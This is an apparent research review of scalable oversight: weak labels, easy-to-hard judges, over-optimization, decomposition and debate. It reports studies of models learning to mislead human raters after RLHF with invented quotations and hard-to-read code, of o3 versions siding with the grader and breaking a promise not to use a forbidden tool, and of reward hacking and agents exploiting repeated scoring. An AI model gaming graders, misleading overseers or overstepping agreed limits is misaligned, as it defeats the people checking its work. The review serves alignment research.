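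Many of the agents' methods compare the weak labels with what the student has already learned. One estimates when the overseer tends to be wrong and combines each label with the student's own prediction, giving more weight to whichever seems more reliable. Another keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit which examples the student treats as similar. A third method trains first on the overseer's most confident labels, then on all of them at half the learning rate. These three methods recovered 78%, 75% and 68% of the gap.

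The 97% figure probably overstates what an overseer could achieve, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them indirect access to the correct labels. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the true label. The researchers also tested two of the methods on new subjects. The best one worked in both mathematics and programming, but the other worked only in mathematics. When they applied the method that had recovered 78% to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the margin of error.

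### When the model searches for its overseer's mistakes

In all of these experiments on weak labels, the overseer's errors were fixed before the student started learning. In reinforcement learning, however, the model's own attempts determine what the overseer judges next. Suppose a judge passes only 10% of flawed proofs overall, but 80% of those that cite an invented theorem. Few of the model's early proofs cite one, but these earn more reward than other flawed proofs, so training makes them more common. If every flawed proof eventually cites an invented theorem, the judge will pass 80% of them, even though the judge hasn't changed. The effective-label formula assumes a fixed error rate, so it would badly overstate the value of these labels.

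In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

The passage-reading model trained with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments in the same task, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. In a pilot study, people usually checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

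The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. Each had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They approved the model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after reinforcement learning, but those answers were barely more correct.

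| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, the judges went from slightly better than guessing before training to worse than guessing after it. Collecting more of their labels at that point would have taught a model to favor wrong answers. The judges had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs afterward.

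The trained model's wrong answers were more persuasive. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, all of which a wrong program could pass. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the original dataset, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

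These numbers are in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post about the critique, says Wen defended the set-up as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

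As a check, the researchers in the original study also rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, but this doesn't rule out a fault in the other rewards. The study therefore shows that a model that has exploited a poor reward can badly mislead people, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in practice.

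### Learning to please the grader

A model could exploit an overseer's mistakes by learning particular tricks that happened to earn reward, or by learning to work out what its grader wants and provide that. The second would be harder to fix, because the model could look for the weaknesses of any new grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test for this second behavior in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

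A model that wants to help and a model that wants to please its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work, so the researchers gave models false beliefs that would make the two act differently. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader liked, the grader's preferences mattered more to the model than the users' did.

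They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model was trained to please, but it often failed on the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, the results changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

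In another experiment, which tested honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

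The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, which suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In the same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

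These experiments did not vary how many of the grader's verdicts were wrong, so they can't show that unreliable labels cause reward-seeking. Even with perfectly accurate labels on easy tasks, a model could learn to aim for the grader's approval, and nobody would notice because getting an accurate grader's approval means doing the task well. On hard tasks, each wrong label rewards the model for following the grader instead of doing what the overseer intended. Training only on easy tasks avoids that reward, but it gives the team fewer cases that could reveal what the model has learned.

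### Could better overseers remove the problem?

Supporters of training on hard tasks can reply that the problem is the labels, which an overseer can improve while keeping the tasks. The check by Wen, Zhong and colleagues supports this, since correct rewards made their models more accurate on the same problems. Burns and colleagues see better oversight and better generalization as complementary. An overseer with good tools makes fewer mistakes, and a student that generalizes well copies fewer of those that remain. Training can also rely less on labels. The confidence loss does this by giving weight to the student's own predictions, and unsupervised elicitation uses no labels from an overseer at all.

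The reply is convincing if the tools catch the particular mistakes that training would otherwise reward. An assistant that helps people find ordinary bugs may be little use against programs that have been selected for getting past people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that most research on such tools had not tested them on misleading errors. They also tried a detector that works on a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but hardly better than chance on the programs from their own model. (If bugs distorted that model's training, this comparison may not carry over to others.)

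Better oversight can also come too late. Højmark and colleagues warn that once a model has learned to seek its grader's approval, correcting its bad behaviour may only teach it what the new grader rewards. This is a reason to improve the labels before a long run of reinforcement learning and to keep checking them during it. An overseer could have experts spend far more time than usual examining a small random sample of the model's latest work. If the usual ratings keep rising but the experts' ratings do not, the model is learning to win approval without doing better work, and more training on the same labels will make this worse.

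## Judges trained on easy tasks and used on hard ones

Overseers who can reliably label only easy tasks may still be able to get feedback on hard ones. They can train a judge, in the form of a reward model, on labels for easy tasks and use it to score a model's attempts at hard tasks, which then need no labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this on competition mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Their judge was good at picking answers from many attempts at a hard problem, but when they used it in reinforcement learning, nearly all of the improvement came on easy problems.

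### Why judging might carry over better than solving

The plan assumes that judging is easier than solving. A model solving a competition problem has to find an approach that works, while a judge only has to check whether each step of a given solution follows. Many steps in a hard solution, such as dividing both sides of an equation by the same number, also occur in easy ones. The judge can make mistakes and still be useful, as long as it tends to score sound solutions above flawed ones.

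Small models are better judges than you would expect from their size. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models grade olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones, so guessing scores 50%. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 76.6%, and the strongest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%.

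Judging also seems to be partly a separate skill from solving. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on similar problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. Its ability to judge proofs stayed the same on one test and got slightly worse on four others. An overseer may therefore be able to train a good judge that is a poor solver, but can't count on judges improving just because models get better at solving.

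The assumption is weakest when a judge has to confirm that a long argument contains no mistakes. A judge can reject a proof after finding one mistake, but has to rule out every mistake to accept it. Naik and colleagues read the flawed proofs that judges had accepted and found that the judge had often repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, or had supplied a missing argument itself without noticing the gap. The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but rejected correct ones only 1.1 points more often.

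Models also produce more flawed work on hard tasks, so a judge's approval can be much less reliable there even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound solutions and 10% of flawed ones, however hard the problem. If half of a model's attempts are sound, then 90% of those that pass are sound. If only 5% are sound, the judge passes sound solutions equal to 4.5% of all attempts and flawed ones equal to 9.5%, so only about a third of those that pass are sound.

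### Marking answers and marking steps

Sun and colleagues used the MATH dataset, which has five difficulty levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and used the solutions and answers to those problems. For levels 4 and 5, they kept only the questions. The models were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

They trained three kinds of judges. An outcome reward model learns from marks on final answers, a process reward model learns from marks on each step, and the third kind learns from both.

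Marking each step of a solution is expensive. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human marks on steps in MATH solutions. Sun and colleagues recount that this work found process reward models significantly better than outcome reward models at choosing among a model's solutions. An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues also favoured process reward models for choosing solutions, but found little difference between the two in reinforcement learning.

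A cheaper method, Math-Shepherd, needs no human marks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that it scores a step by how often a model continuing from there reaches the known answer. Some of the AI labellers in Chan and colleagues' biology study scored steps the same way. Pandit and colleagues object that this measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step would score well if the model usually recovered from it.

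Sun and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter judges on balanced sets of right and wrong examples. The outcome judge classified 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of final answers correctly, and the process judge classified 80.4% of steps and 63.5% of answers correctly. The combined judge nearly matched the process judge on steps, at 79.8%, and beat both on answers, at 74.4%. The outcome judge did better than chance on steps even though it had never trained on step marks. Its verdicts agreed more with the process judge's than with the final-answer marks it had trained on, so it had probably learned to look for bad reasoning.

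### Choosing among many attempts

The simplest way to use a judge is to have a model attempt a problem many times and have the judge help choose the answer. Majority voting picks the most common answer. Weighted voting gives each attempt a vote equal to the judge's score for it. Sun and colleagues calculated that score by multiplying the scores of the attempt's steps.

In one level 5 problem, a robot takes two and a half hours to travel a kilometre, and the solver has to find the length of a hallway that it crosses in 90 seconds. The correct answer is 10 metres. The model answered 36 in 139 attempts and 10 in 99, because many attempts mixed up hours and seconds. The judge gave those attempts very low scores. When the votes were weighted by the judge's scores, 36 got 11.3 and 10 got 23.7, so the right answer won.

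On MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from all five difficulty levels, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 24.8% with one attempt per problem. It scored 46.0% with a majority vote over 256 attempts and 52.5% with the judge and 1,024 attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from making many attempts, and the judge added roughly six points. The judge's advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, which is the study's best evidence that judging carries over to harder tasks. The judge helped most in algebra and precalculus and least in counting and probability. A 7-billion-parameter judge also improved the larger model's results, which is encouraging for overseers weaker than the model they supervise.

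Sun and colleagues conclude that judges generalize from easy to hard better than solvers do. But in their experiments, solvers trained only on easy solutions did no worse on hard problems than solvers trained on solutions from every level. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.9% of hard problems after fine-tuning on easy solutions and 13.7% after fine-tuning on every level. The solver therefore had no obvious loss for a judge to make up, but the difference is only three problems, too few to show much else.

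A judge also can't choose a right answer that the model never produces. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter programming model on easy problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges. It solved 19.0% of introductory problems, 5.3% of interview problems and 2.0% of competition problems on the first attempt. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one correct program for 44.0%, 18.3% and 8.0% of the problems in those categories. Those are the highest scores a perfect judge could reach by choosing one of the 16 programs.

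### Reinforcement learning helped mainly on easy problems

Raising that ceiling requires using the judge's scores to train the model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on easy solutions, then trained it further with two kinds of reinforcement learning. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model attempts problems throughout training and is adjusted based on each attempt's score. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of attempts in which one scored well above the other. The table gives accuracy on MATH500. Where a model had a step judge, the judge learned from Math-Shepherd labels on easy problems. Training with the judge also used final answers where available.

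| Further training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy questions, answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO, all questions, answers to all | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| PPO, all questions, easy-trained judge | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, easy questions, easy-trained judge | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, all questions, easy-trained judge | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

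The headline result is 34.0%, one point above the previous best for this kind of training. But the best model solved 23 more of the test's 238 easy problems than before and only three more of its 262 hard ones, and chance could easily account for those three.

It isn't clear that the judge's feedback on hard questions helped. DPO did just as well without hard questions, and adding them made the model worse at hard problems than it had been before reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues did not run PPO with the judge on easy questions alone, which would have shown whether the hard questions helped PPO.

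PPO with the judge did solve more of the hard problems than PPO with the correct answers to every problem, which solved 13.4%. The same happened with PRM800K's human labels. PPO with the judge raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%, while PPO with all the answers lowered it to 10.7%. This may be because the model rarely reached a correct answer on hard problems, so it could learn little from the answer key, whereas a step judge can reward correct early steps. These differences are also small, at most 11 problems.

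Sun and colleagues did use some hard labels indirectly. They chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions on 500 further problems from all five levels. An overseer with no answers to hard problems could not do this.

### Step judges on harder proofs

Models have since learned to solve most problems like those in MATH, and judges are now needed for olympiad and research proofs. Judges trained on easier problems often do badly on these proofs. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general models asked to criticise each step.

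Pandit and colleagues asked judges to find the first wrong step in olympiad solutions written by leading 2025 models. A 72-billion-parameter step judge scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older test made up mostly of problems with short answers. Weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and flawed solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores close to zero. The new solutions came from stronger models, whose mistakes may be subtler, so the harder problems may explain only part of the drop.

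Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared training data more directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on PRM800K's human labels and another on labels from the proof checker Lean. To get the Lean labels, they had Claude models write competition-level proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of formal code. Lean checked the code in order, and the researchers labelled every step before the first failure correct and every step from that point on incorrect. They used a second model to discard failures that came only from the code. This gave them 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps labelled without human marking.

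| Test | Before training | Human labels, mostly easier problems | Lean labels, harder proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Hard2Verify, olympiad solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench, olympiad proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

Training on the easier problems carried over to judging Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, although some of the 26-point gain may come from learning to answer in the required format, since the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. It hardly carried over to proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When choosing one of 16 such proofs, the judge trained on human labels picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for choosing at random. The judge trained on Lean labels did slightly better, at 35.9%. The judge trained on human labels accepted about 79% of the proofs, of which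 only 30% were correct.

Many of the Lean labels were wrong. In a blind check of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, another model judged 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps of each kind to be sound. The labels on correct proofs were much more reliable. Harder material with many bad labels still produced a better judge of olympiad proofs than easier material with human labels. But the two sets also differed in form, because PRM800K contains mostly solutions with a final answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of training on proofs. Using the proof-marking team's undergraduate proofs would at least avoid that difference in form.

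Larger models without special training do better, and the best commercial model in the study, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench. More advanced mathematics is still hard to judge. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the strongest models mostly scored between 60 and 65, again because they accepted invalid proofs. They also reached some correct verdicts for bad reasons, so a test that checks only verdicts overstates how well they judge.

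Some of this weakness comes from how people use the judges. Naik and colleagues had an AI agent search for better prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The agent found 12 that together caught all but 3 of 140 errors in flawed proofs. Under one of them, the model has to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was not trivial, so its tendency to fill gaps helps to find them. Used alone, the strictest prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so the researchers combined general and specialized prompts and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and also worked for models that were not used in the search.

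The search used 200 expert-graded olympiad proofs, and the researchers chose the final combination using 400 more. The team could likewise use its marked research-level proofs to find the best way to apply a judge trained on undergraduate proofs. A few dozen would be too few to train a judge but might be enough to choose between several ways of using one.

### Training against a judge until it fails

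So far the judge has only assessed whatever a model happened to produce. Training against the judge's scores, or selecting heavily on them, favours the attempts it overrates. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a mistake but gets a perfect score from the judge. The chance that such an attempt appears is 1.6% among 16 attempts and 64% among 1,024. If one does appear, anyone who always picks the highest-scoring attempt is likely to pick it. Weighted voting is safer because one overrated attempt has only one vote. Sun and colleagues found that it worked better than picking the highest score, and suspected this was the reason.

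Researchers call the general problem over-optimization. Past some point, raising the judge's score lowers the true quality of the work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023, with a fixed reward model standing in for human opinion. They trained other reward models to imitate the fixed one, optimized language models against the imitations, and tracked the scores from both. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as the degree to which the model exploits its judge's quirks.

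*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* summarises how the true score rose at first and then fell. The rise was roughly proportional to √*K*, where *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started. During the rise, quadrupling *K* only about doubled the improvement. Training methods that learn directly from preferences, with no separate reward model, show the same rise and fall.

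*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models led to higher true scores in work by Gao and colleagues, while the size of the model being trained made little difference across the two sizes they tried. Retraining the judge on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before. The same survey notes that judges with better reasoning are not necessarily harder to exploit.

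None of these measurements varied the difficulty of the judge's training tasks, but there are reasons to expect a judge trained on easy work to fail sooner on hard work. It starts out accepting more flawed attempts, and training the model against it will make the flaws it misses more common, as happened when trained models misled human raters. The usual remedies are also weaker. Retraining the judge on the model's latest hard attempts requires labels that the overseer lacks. Overseers can also use several judges and distrust scores on which they disagree, but judges that all learned from the same undergraduate proofs may all miss an invented citation.

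*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a step judge rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. In an example from Sun and colleagues, their fine-tuned model was asked for the surface area in square inches of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. It didn't convert feet to inches and answered 6 instead of 864. After PPO, its style changed to much shorter steps, most of them beginning with "So", but it still answered 6. Nearly every step is correct if the lengths are in feet, so a judge that checks steps one at a time could easily pass them all.

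Step rewards may also be hard to use outside mathematics. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many designs on logic and linear algebra problems and found none that worked, partly because a sensible reward for one kind of problem did not suit the other. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that outcome reward models transfer more easily between subjects, since any finished answer can be judged correct or not, while each subject needs its own definition of a step. An overseer who wants a judge to work on harder tasks in a different subject may therefore do better by grading whole answers, even though grading steps gives more information about where the work went wrong.

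## Splitting a hard task into parts that people can judge

Overseers would not have to choose between judging hard tasks badly and training on easy ones if they could break a hard judgment into questions they can answer reliably. Researchers call this approach decomposition. The methods in this section combine judgments of the parts into a verdict on the whole, whereas He and colleagues used the parts of hard problems as training material. Three proposals from 2018 still shape the field, and in all of them AI systems do most of the work while people answer small questions.

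### Three ways to divide a judgment

Suppose the proof-marking team has to judge a forty-page proof that none of its experts can assess as a whole.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which an expert works with several copies of the model being trained. To judge whether a proof is valid, for example, the expert splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the lemmas imply the theorem and whether the proof of each lemma is correct. Each copy answers one question, and the expert combines the answers into a verdict. The developers then train the model to give that verdict directly.

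At first the model's answers are useless, so the expert can settle only questions that need no help, such as whether one line follows from the line before. Once the model learns to answer those, the expert can use it to judge a paragraph. The model then learns to judge paragraphs, which lets the expert judge a lemma, and so on up to the whole proof. The method assumes that an expert with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, though the improvement in each round can be small.

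Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a rule rearranges up to 64 items, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications. Applying the rule 20 times is the same as applying it ten times and then ten more, so the puzzle splits into easier versions of itself. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. But a program split the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show that experts can divide real problems well.

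Recursive reward modelling, proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018), applies the same idea to evaluation. For the forty-page proof, developers would first train assistants on narrow jobs that people can judge, such as summarizing the argument or checking that a cited theorem applies. Experts would use the assistants' reports to grade whole proofs, and developers would use those grades to train a more capable system. That system could later help people evaluate even harder tasks.

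The assistants' jobs have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks that a proof establishes the intended theorem, training may produce excellent proofs of weaker theorems. Leike and his co-authors suggest having one AI system propose the list of jobs and another look for omissions.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge and one's gain is the other's loss. For example, one model might defend the forty-page proof while the other argues that Lemma 12 is false. The defender says that the lemma follows from a published theorem, and the critic answers that the theorem covers only finite groups, while the group in Lemma 12 is infinite. The judge can look up the theorem and settle that point without reading the rest of the proof. The method depends on the paper's central claim, that lying is harder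 than refuting a lie.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If a calculation has 1,024 steps, the defender states the result at the halfway point and the critic says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

Irving and colleagues use this idea to show how much debate could achieve in theory. Let *H* be a judge who can check only short arguments. When the judge marks one model's argument *x* for an answer to question *q*, the model can succeed if

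∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

meaning that some argument satisfies the judge. With a critic, the condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

meaning that some argument satisfies the judge whatever reply *y* the critic makes. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With enough turns and perfect players, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. (Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Researchers believe this class is far larger than the class of problems whose answers are quick to check directly.

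Real debaters are not perfect, and the first experiment was small. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. When competing programs chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Summarizing books from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on a task that takes people many hours. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 summarized them one by one, using its summaries of earlier passages as context. The model then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and summarized the results in groups of up to eight. One more round usually produced a summary of the whole book.

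Paid labellers first wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better summary from pairs the model had written, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. At each level, the labellers compared a summary only with the text it was written from, so they could supervise the work without reading the book.

The test used 40 popular books published in 2020, after the model's training data ended. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human-written summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

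A model trained only on each book's opening passages and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. This result is encouraging for an overseer who can judge only small pieces, although every level involved the same kind of task.

Summaries of whole books were rated well below the individual summaries because mistakes passed from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, described it as a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level would see the proposal in the input and could approve a summary that repeated it. Themes could also disappear. If small hints of resentment run through a novel, each may be too minor for its chapter's summary, and the final summary will not mention resentment.

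Wu and colleagues thought letting labellers consult the original text would help, but GPT-3 could read only a page or two at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they could look up the dance. The omitted theme is a harder problem, because labellers would have to know what to look for.

### How errors add up

Errors compound when an expert judges a proof in 20 parts, just as they do when a model solves a twenty-step problem. If errors are independent, an expert who is 95% accurate on each part has a 36% chance of judging all 20 correctly, and one who is 98% accurate has a 67% chance. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in their puzzles, where accuracy fell with each added level because one answer relied on several others.

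These figures make decomposition look worse than it is. If the expert accepts a proof only when every part passes, 36% is the share of sound proofs accepted. To accept a proof with one flawed part, the expert has to miss the flaw and pass the other 19 parts, which happens 2% of the time (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹). Nearly all the wrong verdicts are therefore rejections of sound proofs, and a second opinion on each rejected part can correct most of them. The table assumes 95% accuracy and 16 minutes per part, the time per step in Pandit and colleagues' study.

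| What experts check | Judgments per sound proof | Time | Sound proofs accepted | Proofs with one flaw accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part, once | 20 | 5.3 hours | 36% | 2% |
| Every part, with a second opinion before rejecting it | 21 | 5.6 hours | 95% | 9% |
| Every part, by a majority of three | 42 | 11.2 hours | 86% | Under 1% |
| One part, named by a critic | 1 | 16 minutes | 95% | 32% |

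A second opinion adds little checking because an expert wrongly rejects only about one part of a sound proof. The majority vote takes twice as much checking as a single expert, not three times as much, because the third expert is needed only when the first two disagree. In the last row, the critic finds the flaw in 70% of flawed proofs and names a sound part in the rest.

If 2% of parts fool every expert, however, no number of votes can raise the chance of 20 correct judgments above 67%.

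Shared mistakes do more damage when a critic chooses which part experts judge. Suppose experts are all right about the same 19 parts in 20 and always wrong about the other one. Their average accuracy is 95%, but a critic that can find the part they misjudge will get a sound proof rejected every time. The average would be a poor guide even if the critic found that part only sometimes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. A team using debate should measure both rates on the parts that debaters dispute.

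### Do critics and debates help judges?

In his 2024 talk, Leike described an early OpenAI experiment that trained critic models on code that people had deliberately put bugs into. The critics missed fewer bugs than before, but when people used them to tell working programs from faulty ones, the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. One group judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates debate's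 advantage, because the debate group started below 50%, where even random changes of mind would tend to raise accuracy.

Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further. These labels are still weak. If errors are random, the budget formula implies that matching one clean label takes about 40 labels that are right 57.6% of the time, or about 10 that are right 65.3% of the time.

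Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell with debate, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. In those three, the critic recognized wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a team can test for both conditions before using debate.

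Most of the benefit in that study came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single good critique may provide much of the benefit of debate.

Critics may help more during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics and used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When they also trained the model to criticize its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy reached 77.3% when they trained the model with the correct answers.

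The two-point difference in peak accuracy is small, and avoiding the later decline matters more to an overseer without an answer key. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The word limit prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes.

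People are vulnerable to similar tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points is probably too high for an ordinary debate, but it may be more realistic for debates with a model that a long training run has made good at persuading judges.

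### When the parts still need judgment

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, objects that some parts of a hard judgment will themselves be hard to judge. For example, part of deciding whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals might be judging how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system. Experts could disagree about that, and an error there could invalidate the overall assessment.

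As a partial reply, the same researchers say that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They regard it as an open question how often this is true in alignment research. It is more plausible for proofs, where whether a cited theorem applies is usually a much narrower question than whether the proof is valid.

Another objection is that people may judge every part correctly and still combine the answers badly. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%. Debate and similar methods usually depend on the parts logically implying the conclusion, so they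 offer little help in weighing overlapping evidence.

This problem affects proofs less because a proof's conclusion requires every part to be right. If an expert's mistakes cluster in a few proofs, perhaps because the expert misread a definition, the chance of judging a whole proof correctly is higher than 36%.

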